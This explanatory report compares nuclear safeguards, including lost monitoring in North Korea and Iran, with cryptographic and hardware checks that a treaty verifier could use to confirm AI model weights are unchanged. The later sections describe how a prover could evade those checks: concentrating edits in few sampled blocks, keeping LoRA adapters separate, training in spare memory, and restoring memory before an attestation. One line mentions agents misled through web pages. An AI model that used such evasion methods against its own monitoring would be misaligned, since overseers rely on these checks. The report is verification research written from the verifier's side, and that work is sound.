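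According to *A realistic and flexible safeguards approach for the Finnish encapsulation plant*, the original idea was to measure each spent fuel assembly late in the process, in the plant's handling cell. But in *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* (2023), an IAEA inspector told Lam Redondo that inspectors needed to verify the fuel before it went to the encapsulation plant. Measuring early leaves time to investigate a doubtful result without holding up the plant, but seals and cameras then have to cover the journey as well. For fuel from the Loviisa reactors, that journey runs from Finland's south coast to its west coast.

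Encapsulation is the last stage at which anyone can see the assemblies. Finch and colleagues expect it to use mostly standard equipment, though cameras inside a shielded cell must withstand radiation and need backups. They suggest two independent seals on each transport cask for the trip to the repository. Casks might travel daily, so the operator would almost certainly have to attach and remove the seals.

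Each canister also needs a unique identifier. Engraving a number on the outside could start corrosion, which is unacceptable in a container that has to last so long underground. Weight, temperature and radiation don't distinguish canisters well, because an operator will probably load them to be as alike as possible. One proposal is to mill a pattern into the inner surface of the lid and use ultrasound to read both the pattern and the random flow of copper in the weld. In 2018 this was still a laboratory demonstration.

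The containment in an underground repository is the rock itself, which has no clear outer surface to inspect. The state has to declare a restricted zone where nobody may dig. While the repository is open, instruments at every shaft and tunnel must show that canisters go in and none comes out. This is difficult because old fuel emits less radiation, casks block much of what remains, and somebody could hide a canister in a load of excavated rock. Finch and colleagues think no single method would be enough and recommend several independent ones at each entrance, possibly including scales to detect a canister's weight. Lam Redondo adds that seismic monitoring could detect someone tunnelling in from outside.

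All this is still a plan. Lam Redondo expected the Finnish facilities to be fully operational by 2025. When Posiva received the licence in October 2026, it still had tests and inspections to finish and gave no date for the first disposal.

### When continuity is worth paying for

Sandia National Laboratories describes measurements of nuclear material as complicated and time-consuming, and says that containment and surveillance save substantial time and money by making it unnecessary to repeat them. The saving is easy to express. Let M be the cost of measuring again, S the cost of seals and cameras over the same period, and p the chance of a gap that forces inspectors to measure again anyway. Containment and surveillance are cheaper if

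S + pM < M, or equivalently S < (1 − p)M

If measuring again costs 100, seals and cameras cost 10, and p is 5 percent, the expected cost is 15 with seals and cameras and 100 with measuring every time. If measuring again costs only 5, the figures are 10.25 and 5, and inspectors may as well measure every time. M should also account for stopping the plant and exposing people to radiation. In a closed repository, M is so large that inspectors have no alternative to seals, cameras and other monitoring. A large M also makes any gap very expensive, which justifies spending heavily on backups and independent devices to keep p small.

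Model weights are at the easy end of this scale, because hashing them again takes little compute. The usual economic case for continuity of knowledge therefore does not apply to them. Inspectors mostly want to know whether any fuel is missing, and they can find out by measuring it again. A verifier of model weights also needs to know their history, which a new hash does not reveal, so continuity of knowledge is still necessary.

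## What happens when continuity of knowledge is lost

North Korea and Iran ended monitoring, which created gaps in the IAEA's knowledge that it still has not closed years later. A war has since widened the gap in Iran.

### North Korea's fuel rods

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, all of it in 1990. Inspectors checked this with samples from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which is removed when plutonium is separated from fuel, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the separation happened. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in different years. It had probably made more than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

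Measurements of a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in North Korea's Yongbyon reactor might have shown inspectors how long the fuel had been in use and whether the operator had secretly removed an earlier load. But in May and June 1994 North Korea quickly unloaded the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods, in a way that the IAEA said made it impossible to match each rod to its position. Inspectors could still count the rods, but they had lost their best evidence of how the reactor had been operated.

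Later that year North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The rods stayed in a storage pond under IAEA monitoring for eight years. On 22 December 2002, North Korean staff began cutting seals and disabling cameras. The IAEA announced this straight away. Its inspectors left on 31 December, on North Korea's orders. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the matter in February to the UN Security Council, which took no action that year.

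The seals and cameras let other governments know almost at once that the rods were no longer under control, but could not keep the rods in the pond. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed all of them, and an unofficial American delegation found the pond empty in January 2004. This confirmed that the rods were gone, but not how much plutonium they had yielded. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

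Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement. They confirmed that the reactor, the reprocessing plant and three other facilities were shut down, and put seals and cameras back. This gave the IAEA a limited new baseline from which it could confirm that those facilities were idle. The agreement gave inspectors no access to the plutonium North Korea had separated since 2002, so the IAEA could not tell how much there was or where it was.

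In 2008 North Korea declared a total of less than 40 kg of plutonium and gave American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records. Checking the records properly would have required samples of equipment and waste, as in 1992. North Korea refused, and talks on verification broke down that December. In April 2009 the country again stopped cooperating. IAEA inspectors removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left, and the agency has since had to rely largely on satellite images.

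In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. The hall was in the fuel fabrication plant at Yongbyon, which inspectors had monitored until April 2009. North Korea had presumably been developing centrifuges somewhere else for years. The cameras in place from 2007 to 2009 covered only the facilities in the agreement, so even an unbroken record from them would not have revealed that work.

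### Iran's withheld recordings

Ordinary safeguards cover nuclear material. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), also let the IAEA monitor workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main spinning parts of some centrifuges. These parts contain no uranium, but a state with an unknown number of spare centrifuges could install them in a secret plant.

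The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year and stopped implementing it altogether on 23 February 2021. The IAEA (2022) describes a temporary compromise in which the extra cameras and instruments kept running and the data stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would get the data and could fill in the missing months.

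This depended on the recordings surviving. In June 2021, after an alleged sabotage attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, Iran removed the four cameras there. When inspectors saw them in September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. In December, Iran agreed to let the IAEA install replacements. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the new cameras would help the agency "put the story back together". By June 2022 the IAEA had concluded that it could never fully recover continuity of knowledge of rotor and bellows production since February 2021, because of the lost data. It could still check Iran's future declarations against whatever recordings and other information remained.

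Iran then ended the compromise. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2022) records that the agency removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems between 9 and 11 June 2022, at Iran's request. It stored the equipment at the sites under IAEA seals.

In the November issue, the IAEA set out what a new baseline would require if Iran returned to the deal. Inspectors would have to confirm that the recordings from before June 2022 were genuine, complete and accurate by comparing them with Iran's declarations. Iran would have to hand over all related records, and inspectors would have to check them for consistency. For the months after June 2022, there were no recordings to check the records against. The IAEA expected that establishing the baseline would take considerable time and that the result would be uncertain, more so the longer the gap lasted.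 Even afterwards, it would not be able to rule out that Iran's activity during the gap had been much higher or lower than before.

### The strikes of June 2025

Until June 2025, the damage was mostly limited to the monitoring that the JCPOA had added. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium, although they had to estimate the amount still inside the machines. They could therefore track Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent usual for weapons. As in North Korea, good information did not stop the activity, and the stock grew from 55.6 kg in August 2022 to 440.9 kg in June 2025.

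Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Inspectors had visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, so their knowledge was unusually recent. According to the IAEA's September 2025 quarterly report, Iran's foreign minister wrote on the first day of the attacks to announce "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded plant. By the end of June, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

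Inspectors regained some access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) shows that by 27 February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. They had not been allowed into any of the damaged facilities. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections.

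### The position in November 2026

In the most recent quarter, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, from 12 to 15 September. The IAEA has recorded visits to the other undamaged sites since June 2025, although the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility inspected since then. Bushehr appears to be the only one inspected since the attacks of February 2026. It runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 percent, so inspecting it provides no information about the material that worries other governments most.

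The 440.9 kg is an estimate for 13 June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and past operating records. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as a yardstick for one nuclear explosive made from highly enriched uranium. At 60 percent enrichment, 41.7 kg of uranium contains that much (25 / 0.6). The stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, and the unverified 8 kg was about a fifth of the amount needed for one. Now the whole stock is unverified, and the agency cannot give its size, composition or location. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, so by mid-November 2026 the check was about 16 months overdue.

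Much of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan before the war. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The vehicles might have been clearing rubble or removing uranium, and satellite images cannot show which. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western powers believe most of the stock is still intact.

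Another enrichment plant at Isfahan presents a different problem, because inspectors have never seen it and so have no earlier measurement to compare with. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

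Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss resuming monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, but that it would resume full safeguards once conditions permitted. At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, quotes their joint statement that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium "for a year and a half".

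The board had already voted in September to report Iran to the Security Council. According to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), 23 members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can each veto action by the Council, so the report may have no more immediate effect than the one on North Korea in 2003.

### Measuring the uranium again

In September 2025 the IAEA wrote that its loss of knowledge about current uranium stocks in Iran urgently needed to be addressed. It also said that it would not be able to restore its lost continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water (which some reactors use) and uranium ore concentrate.

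Inspectors could in principle re-establish how much uranium Iran has, because the material still exists and they can measure it. The highly enriched part is mostly uranium hexafluoride, which operators store in cylinders. If Iran presented the cylinders, inspectors could weigh them, measure the enrichment and compare the total with the estimate for June 2025, even without surveillance footage from the intervening months.

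The comparison is simple if everything is there. Suppose, though, that inspectors find 400 kg. With no declared receipts or shipments, the material unaccounted for is

MUF = 440.9 + 0 − 0 − 400 = 40.9 kg

The missing uranium is nearly enough for one weapon by the IAEA's yardstick. Iran might have hidden it, or a bomb might have burst a few cylinders. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves uranium compounds behind, so samples from the rubble could help inspectors tell which happened. The longer the site stays closed, the more time there is for someone to clear the rubble or for the material to disperse.

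Even if inspectors found all 440.9 kg, some of it could be a replacement for missing material. Iran also had about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5 percent in June 2025, and a hidden plant could have enriched some of it further. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the lower-enriched stock too, and they would still want to know how many centrifuges Iran has.

### Reconstructing what the workshops made

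Before the attacks, inspectors could count the centrifuges installed in the three enrichment plants they visited, and there were more than 20,000. They could not count machines or parts that nobody had shown them. To estimate these, they would have to start from the last verified inventory, in February 2021, and work forwards:

parts in stock now = parts in stock in February 2021 + parts made since − parts used or broken since

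Suppose, using invented figures, that Iran started with 500 rotors and recorded making another 5,000, using 4,500 and breaking 300. It should have 700 left, and inspectors count 700 in the store. But if the workshops actually made 6,000, and somebody hid the extra 1,000 and left them out of the records, the count would still match. Inspectors can test whether the records are consistent, but this doesn't show that they are complete.

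Independent evidence, such as a supplier's records of how much carbon fibre Iran bought for rotor tubes, could narrow the range. But this evidence was also incomplete, because by September 2022 the IAEA could no longer confirm how far Iran was using carbon fibre that the agency had not monitored. The 2025 attacks destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit other centrifuge workshops. They also hit sites where the IAEA had left equipment under seal, so some of the old recordings may be lost.

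A complete count of centrifuges would let inspectors put the known machines under surveillance and track them from then on, even if nobody could verify what had happened before. A second inventory a year later would show whether any of those machines had been removed, but it would not reveal a cache of rotors from 2023.

### Evidence that outlasts a gap

Inspectors had no cameras or seals on North Korea's early plutonium, but they learned some things about it from the americium that had built up inside. The Yongbyon reactor's graphite core may still contain similar evidence, because neutrons gradually change the mix of isotopes in the graphite's trace impurities. With enough samples, scientists could estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime, even without trustworthy records. They would need access to the core, and would still not know where the plutonium went.

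The activity itself produces this evidence, and an operator can't easily remove it. The recordings at Karaj were much more fragile, because they could be lost with a single storage device. Seals helped only while Iran let inspectors return and examine what was behind them.

After a gap in monitoring, an inspector could wipe an AI accelerator's memory to establish a new starting point, but this would not show whether the chip had trained another model during the gap. To find that out, the inspector would need some trace of the training that had survived both the prover's attempts to remove it and the wipe.

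## Cryptographic checks that model weights are unchanged

Hashing an AI model's weights again is the equivalent of remeasuring nuclear material. The result is exact, and the check doesn't require shutting down a plant or handling radioactive material. The difficulty is that the machine that computes the hash may belong to the party under suspicion.

### Registering a hash and checking it later

The basic procedure has five steps:

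1. The prover hashes the declared weights, in exactly the form in which the accelerators will hold them.
2. The prover registers the hash with the verifier, which commits the prover to those weights.
3. At an inspection, the verifier sends the device a nonce.
4. The device hashes the weights it holds, signs the result together with the nonce, and sends both back.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hash with the registered one.

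A signed statement about what a device has loaded or is running is called an attestation. The verifier doesn't need a copy of the weights, as it would if it asked for a hash of the nonce and the weights together, but it has to trust the device's software. The nonce shows only that the signature is new. A program written to cheat could save the correct hash on the first day and sign it with every later nonce, without reading its memory again.

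Operators often convert a model before using it, for example by rounding 16-bit weights to 8 bits to save memory. The rounded model behaves almost identically but has a different hash. The prover can register the rounded version, but the verifier then needs to know that it came from a permitted model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can establish this by doing the conversion in a protected environment and signing a record of the model's hashes before and after. For a model with 8 billion weights, this added 39 seconds to a conversion that took about 13 minutes.

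### Hash trees

A single hash covers the whole model, so checking it means reading every weight. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a verifier check one part at a time. The prover cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the block hashes in pairs and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. The root is the hash to register.

Suppose there are eight blocks. To prove that block 3 belongs to the registered model, the prover supplies the block and three hashes: one for block 4, one for blocks 1 and 2, and one for blocks 5 to 8. The verifier hashes block 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and should arrive at the root. Doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to the proof.

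Proofs therefore stay short even for a very large model. One trillion 8-bit weights occupy 1 TB, or about 954,000 blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). The number of blocks is slightly less than 2^20, so the tree has 20 levels above the blocks' own hashes. The proof for any one block is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The prover has to supply the block as well as the hashes, because hashes alone don't show that the prover still has the model. The complete tree takes up only about 61 MB, so a prover could delete the model, keep the tree, and still produce any hash in it.

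However, the prover gradually reveals the model by supplying blocks. A verifier that receives 300 random blocks (315 MB) a day will have seen about 11 percent of the weights after a year. If the prover objects, a machine that both sides trust could examine the blocks inside the prover's facility and report only whether they match.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose the verifier picks n blocks at random out of N, and the prover has altered k of them. The chance of picking at least one altered block is

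P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 300 samples, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a change to 1 percent of the blocks (1 − 0.99^300). For a change to a single block, the chance is 300 in 954,000, or about 0.03 percent. To catch that change with 95 percent probability in one check, the verifier would have to examine 95 percent of the model, and might as well hash all of it.

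A prover that knows only some blocks will be checked has the best chance of escaping detection if it concentrates its changes in as few blocks as possible. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, which proposes sampling as a way for customers to audit a cloud company's fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Their blocks are portions of a training run rather than pieces of a file, but the same arithmetic applies. They also advise customers to choose what to check only after the company has committed to all its data, so that the company cannot guess which blocks are safe to alter.

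The number of blocks that change depends on the kind of training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and alters practically every block, even when the adjustments are tiny. Suppose that after rounding to 8 bits, only one weight in 100,000 has a new value. A 1 MiB block holds just over a million weights, so about ten of them change on average. If the changes are spread at random, the chance that a block has none is about 0.003 percent.

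An operator can also retrain only some layers, the successive stages of a model's computation. If a model has 100 layers of equal size, retraining one changes about 1 percent of the blocks.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small additional matrices whose output the model adds to that of the original weights. It is harder to detect if the operator keeps these matrices in a separate file, because no registered block changes even though the model's behaviour may change substantially. Merging the matrices into the weights changes nearly every block in the affected layers.

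| What the prover does | Registered blocks altered | Chance that 300 samples catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes all the weights | Nearly all | Almost 100% |
| Retrains one layer in 100 | About 9,500 | 95% |
| Edits 100 MiB of weights | 100 | 3% |
| Edits weights within one block | 1 | 0.03% |
| Trains a separate LoRA file | 0 | 0 |
| Trains another model in spare memory | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter most for a ban on training. Training usually needs more than 8 bits of precision, so someone training in secret would probably work on a separate copy and leave the declared weights unchanged.

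### Checking the model as it loads

Several recent designs hash the model when a machine loads it and then rely on the hardware to prevent later changes. They use a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer where even the operator should not be able to read or alter what runs. The processor hashes the software as it starts and can sign the result, so a remote party can tell which program is running.

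Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system to let a company prove facts about its models and data to a regulator or customer without disclosing them. It combines an isolated virtual machine on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. The virtual machine copies the model into its protected memory before hashing it, so the host cannot switch files between the check and the use. The virtual machine then signs the hashes of the model, the question and the answer, along with the verifier's challenge.

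Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the processor and the GPU can be trusted, and that an attacker controls the rest of the host computer, including its disks and the software that manages virtual machines. They exclude physical attacks. They used an automated tool to prove that the protocol is secure under these assumptions.

Hashing added by far the most time. For a 15 GB model, it took 27 of the 43 seconds needed to answer a single question. In a session of 50 questions, it took 28 of 256 seconds, or 11 percent, because the system hashed the model only once. Producing the signed reports took about a second in either case.

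At the same speed, one machine would need about half an hour to hash 1 TB. Twenty machines hashing 50 GB each could do it in about 90 seconds. Hashing can also run on the accelerators. Jin and colleagues divide each array of numbers into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the accelerator, and then hash the list of results, which is effectively a two-level hash tree.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses the same kind of hardware for a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which regulators can observe an AI system before its release. The system hashes the weights once per run and includes that hash in the signed record of each answer, so a regulator can confirm that no one has substituted another model. The paper reports an overhead below 1 percent, excluding the initial hash of the weights, which it treats as a one-time step.

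The attacker in the experiments tries to mislead an AI agent through the web pages and messages it reads. The researchers treat the host's operating system as untrusted, rule out physical attacks, and assume that the models come from trusted public sources. A treaty verifier could not make that last assumption about a model the prover had trained.

Cloud customers use trusted execution environments to protect their programs from the company that owns the machines. Under a treaty, the prover might be both the customer and the owner. Its program would already be inside the protected environment and could train the model there, so the prover would not need to break in. The verifier would therefore have to approve the exact program as well as the weights, and check that the signed report identifies that program.

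### What confidential computing protects on an accelerator

Nvidia extended this kind of protection to GPUs with the H100, under the name confidential computing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from IBM and Ohio State University, examines how it works. The GPU and the protected virtual machine agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt or authenticate the data they exchange. Counters prevent anyone from replaying an old encrypted message. A firewall stops the host from reading the protected region of GPU memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers scanned about 4.2 million register fields with the protection on, 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what they all do.

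*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the hardware controls who may read HBM but does not encrypt its contents, so the weights are stored there as plaintext. The accelerator reads the weights every time it processes an input, and encrypting them in memory would slow it down too much. The H100 extends the processor's access controls to the GPU but not its encryption of main memory, so Duddu and colleagues' description of the H100 as extending the processor's memory protection to the GPU is true only of access.

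This leaves a gap for anyone who can physically reach the memory. Gu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company's staff, but a state that owns thousands of accelerators could sacrifice a few while learning to open the package, which is one reason to consider tamper-evident enclosures as well.

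Operators also have to be willing to turn the protection on, even though it slows their systems down. Duddu and colleagues cite benchmarks with a slowdown below 7 percent. Jain and colleagues cite figures of roughly 10 to 20 percent, and say that most inference runs without the protection.

### Checking the weights during use

If the isolation fails after loading, someone could alter the weights in memory without changing the signed record. A runtime check guards against this by testing the data as the accelerator uses it.

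*SILK* takes the most thorough approach, checking weights every time the chip reads them. In its threat model, only the chip is trusted, and an attacker may alter, reorder or replay data anywhere outside it, including in the memory and on the connections. The design does not cover physical attacks or a harmful model that somebody has authorised.

The usual way to check data from untrusted memory is to store a short authentication code beside each piece, which only a holder of a secret key can compute. Fetching these codes takes time. The researchers behind SILK, at Brown University, hide most of the checking information in the weights instead:

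1. A trusted program takes 4-bit weights in groups of 512 and flips the last bit of some of them. It chooses the flips so that each group satisfies an equation that depends on a secret key and on the earlier groups.
2. It chooses flips that do little harm to the model and adjusts later weights to compensate.
3. As the chip reads each group, a guard circuit tests the equation. In the fastest setting, the chip may start computing with a group once the next one has also passed.
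4. The results stay on the chip until the guard has verified a full authentication code covering 32 groups.

The researchers tested the guard in simulation, not on a manufactured chip. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, the guard added 0.41 percent to execution time, compared with 1.95 percent for a scheme with separate codes. At four times the memory speed, the figures were 1.07 and 2.74 percent. The tested models became less than 0.4 percent worse at predicting text on average. The guard and its memory took up an area equal to 25 percent of the small test accelerator.

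Under a treaty, the prover would have to register a version of the model for every secret key, because the flipped bits, and therefore the hash, depend on the key. More seriously, anyone who controls the trusted program can give any model valid checks, so the verifier, or someone it trusts, would have to control that step. Existing accelerators also lack the guard circuit, so this approach would have to wait for new chips.

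*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for phones and other consumer devices to detect whether a reseller has replaced the manufacturer's language model with an unauthorised one. The manufacturer adjusts each layer of the model so that, given certain secret inputs, the layer's output encodes a watermark, which is a hidden pattern of about 20 bits. While the model runs, a protected part of the device periodically copies a few randomly chosen layers and tests their watermarks. It stops the model if any bit is wrong.

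In one example, an attacker has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers, and each check tests 4 layers. The chance that one check misses all the altered layers is C(32, 4) / C(36, 4), or about 61 percent. If the device runs a check every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) the model produces, the chance that all ten checks in 1,000 tokens miss them falls to 0.7 percent. The checks slowed the model by 8 to 9 percent on average.

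Zhang and colleagues also tested the watermarks against fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned 4 of a model's 32 layers, those 4 failed the test and the others passed. When they fine-tuned the whole model, every layer failed. But a watermark is less sensitive than a hash, because a change too small to flip any of a layer's 20 or so bits would pass.

The system also relies on the operating system to correctly identify the memory that holds the running model. If the operating system is compromised, an attacker could present the watermarked model for testing while running another. A manufacturer may be able to trust its own operating system, but a treaty verifier would have to rely on one that the prover controls.

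Even if the right weights are in memory, the accelerator may not be using them. Jin and colleagues address this by recalculating part of the model's work in a trusted environment and comparing the results with those the operator recorded. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow some error. With a common 16-bit format, the error in their inference tests was large enough for an attacker to hide manipulation. With 32-bit numbers, the error was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, and the check worked.

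### The key and firmware behind a signature

A signed answer can be trusted only if the key that signed it and the firmware (built-in software) that controls the key can be trusted. Each H100 GPU has a unique secret fused into the chip at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from this key to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements in the report with reference values from Nvidia.

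Gu and colleagues found that the GPU's attestation report covers matters such as firmware and configuration. The report shows that the GPU is genuine and in the expected state, but not which model is in its memory. Other software, usually in the protected virtual machine, has to provide the hash of the weights. The verifier must therefore trust that software, the processor it runs on and the GPU.

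A prover that obtained an attestation key could sign the registered hash on any computer, without the weights. If the firmware had a flaw or a deliberate back door, a false statement could carry a genuine signature. Researchers have extracted secrets from several commercial trusted execution environments, and Duddu and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only once manufacturers add defences.

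Relying on the manufacturer is a particular problem between rival states. A government checking American data centres through Nvidia's certificates would be relying on an American company, which the US government might compel to sign false certificates. An American verifier would face the same problem with Chinese chips.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is fairly hopeful about the technology. Companies such as Apple and Google already use it to show customers that they cannot read private data, so they have commercial reasons to improve it. But she thinks the biggest problem is whether outsiders can audit the hardware. Work on the H100 shows that such audits are still a long way off. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages, and Nvidia's public accounts are inconsistent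 about which component of the GPU carries out attestation.

### Matching the checks to the four claims

The table compares these checks with the four claims that weights are "unchanged". The first column assumes that the agreement permits the registered model.

| Check | The right model is present | It is unaltered now | It has been unaltered throughout | Nothing else is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
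| Signed hash of all weights | Yes, if the device is honest | Yes, when the device hashes them | No | No |
| Random sample of 300 blocks | Yes, if the blocks come from the device's memory | Only if changes would affect many blocks | No | No |
| Hash at loading, then isolation | Yes | Yes, if the isolation holds | Only since loading | Only if the approved program can do nothing else |
| Authentication on every read | Yes, if a trusted party controls the key | Yes, for the weights the chip reads | Only for reads through the guard | No |
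| Watermarks in sampled layers | Yes, if the watermark stays secret | Only if changes disturb the watermark | Probably, while the model runs under an honest operating system | No |

An ordinary hash or block sample also does not show whether the weights came from the accelerator's memory or from a disk. That requires a timed test. Isolation covers only a single session, so the weights could still be temporarily replaced between sessions.

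Isolation offers a way to approach the last claim without inspecting all of the memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues gave one protected virtual machine exclusive use of the GPU. If the only program in that machine could only load the registered model and answer questions, the operator could not start a training run in the spare memory. Their program can also fine-tune models, so it does not meet this condition. A treaty would need a much more restricted program, and the verifier would have to review its source code to confirm that it had no other functions.

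## Why copying and restoring data breaks the analogy

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since an inspector closed it, whereas a matching hash shows only what a memory contains at the moment it is hashed. This difference comes from the nature of digital data, so a better hash function would not remove it.

### The argument

1. A hash depends only on the data that goes into it, so the hash of a memory depends only on what the memory contains at that time.
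2. Anyone who can read digital data can save it and later restore it exactly.
3. A memory that nobody has touched and a memory whose contents somebody replaced and then restored therefore hold the same data and give the same hash.

If the hashes from two checks match, the verifier can therefore conclude that the memory held the same data both times, but it could have held anything in between. A nonce doesn't help, because it only proves that the answer is fresh.

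Computer security researchers call this the time-of-check-time-of-use problem, and mostly worry about it on small devices. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's electricity use. If the operator checks each sensor's software once per billing cycle, a cheat can install software that reports false readings and put the original back just before the check. Checking at unpredictable times doesn't prevent this if malware can detect the incoming request and erase itself before the check runs.

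De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues turn this into a formal test. The verifier picks a starting time, for example two hours before the check. The cheat controls all the software on the device, and wins if the device passes the check even though its memory differed from the expected contents at some moment since the starting time. A method is secure if every cheat has a negligible chance of winning. An ordinary hash fails because a cheat who restores the memory before the check always wins.

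### Why a seal is different

A broken seal cannot become intact again, so its condition today shows whether it has ever been broken. But the declared weights in a memory can be replaced with other data and then restored any number of times, so finding them there today does not show that they were there all along.

| | Nobody interferes | Somebody interferes and puts the contents back |
|---|---|---|
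| Sealed drum of uranium | Same uranium, intact seal | Same uranium, broken seal |
| Memory holding weights | Same weights, matching hash | Same weights, matching hash |

Real seals do not always preserve evidence of tampering. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), who looked for weaknesses in seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued that a conventional seal must store this evidence until someone inspects it, and that adversaries can too easily hide or erase it, or replace the seal with a counterfeit. *Anti-Evidence Seals* describes current seals as "VERY easy to spoof". Both sources were promoting an alternative, but even on their account, defeating a seal takes some skill and can go wrong, whereas restoring a file is routine and reproduces the original exactly.

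An alternative is a seal that holds a secret from installation and erases it as soon as it detects an intrusion. If the secret is missing at the next inspection, someone has been inside. To hide the intrusion, they would have to restore information they never had, rather than repair damage. The IAEA's electronic seals apply the same principle by erasing their cryptographic keys.

Digital storage can hold evidence about the past as long as a cheater has no copy of its contents. Model weights don't meet this condition, because the prover owns the model and keeps other copies that it can always use to restore the weights.

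### Adding a record of past changes

One way to weaken the argument is to make a record of past changes part of the data that the device hashes. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues do this with a small piece of extra hardware, which they call RATA:

1. The hardware monitors the electrical signals that accompany every write to the protected memory.
2. Whenever a write occurs, it stores the time in a reserved part of that memory, which no software can alter.
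3. When the verifier sends a challenge, the device computes a keyed hash of the protected memory, including the stored time.
4. The verifier checks the hash, and checks that the last write happened before the period in question.

Restoring the original program also writes to memory, so it updates the stored time. A cheater can restore everything except that record. Many low-cost devices have no reliable clock, so a second version stores one of the verifier's challenges instead of the time. If the memory has changed since the last check, the new challenge replaces the old one. The verifier knows when it sent each challenge, so it can work out which two checks the change happened between. The researchers proved that both versions pass their test if the hardware works as specified.

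This method also makes checking faster. *CASU* (2022), which covers similar devices, notes that a device can hash only the 32-byte time record instead of its entire memory.

Checking more often is a poor substitute on these devices. Hashing 4 KB of memory takes one of them about 3.6 million processor cycles, or half a second. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to do its work, the gaps between checks have to be shorter than that, which leaves the device at most 1 / (1 + 3.6), or 22 percent, of its time for its job. Training a model takes much longer than a million cycles, so frequent checks would take up less of an accelerator's time, but they would still leave gaps.

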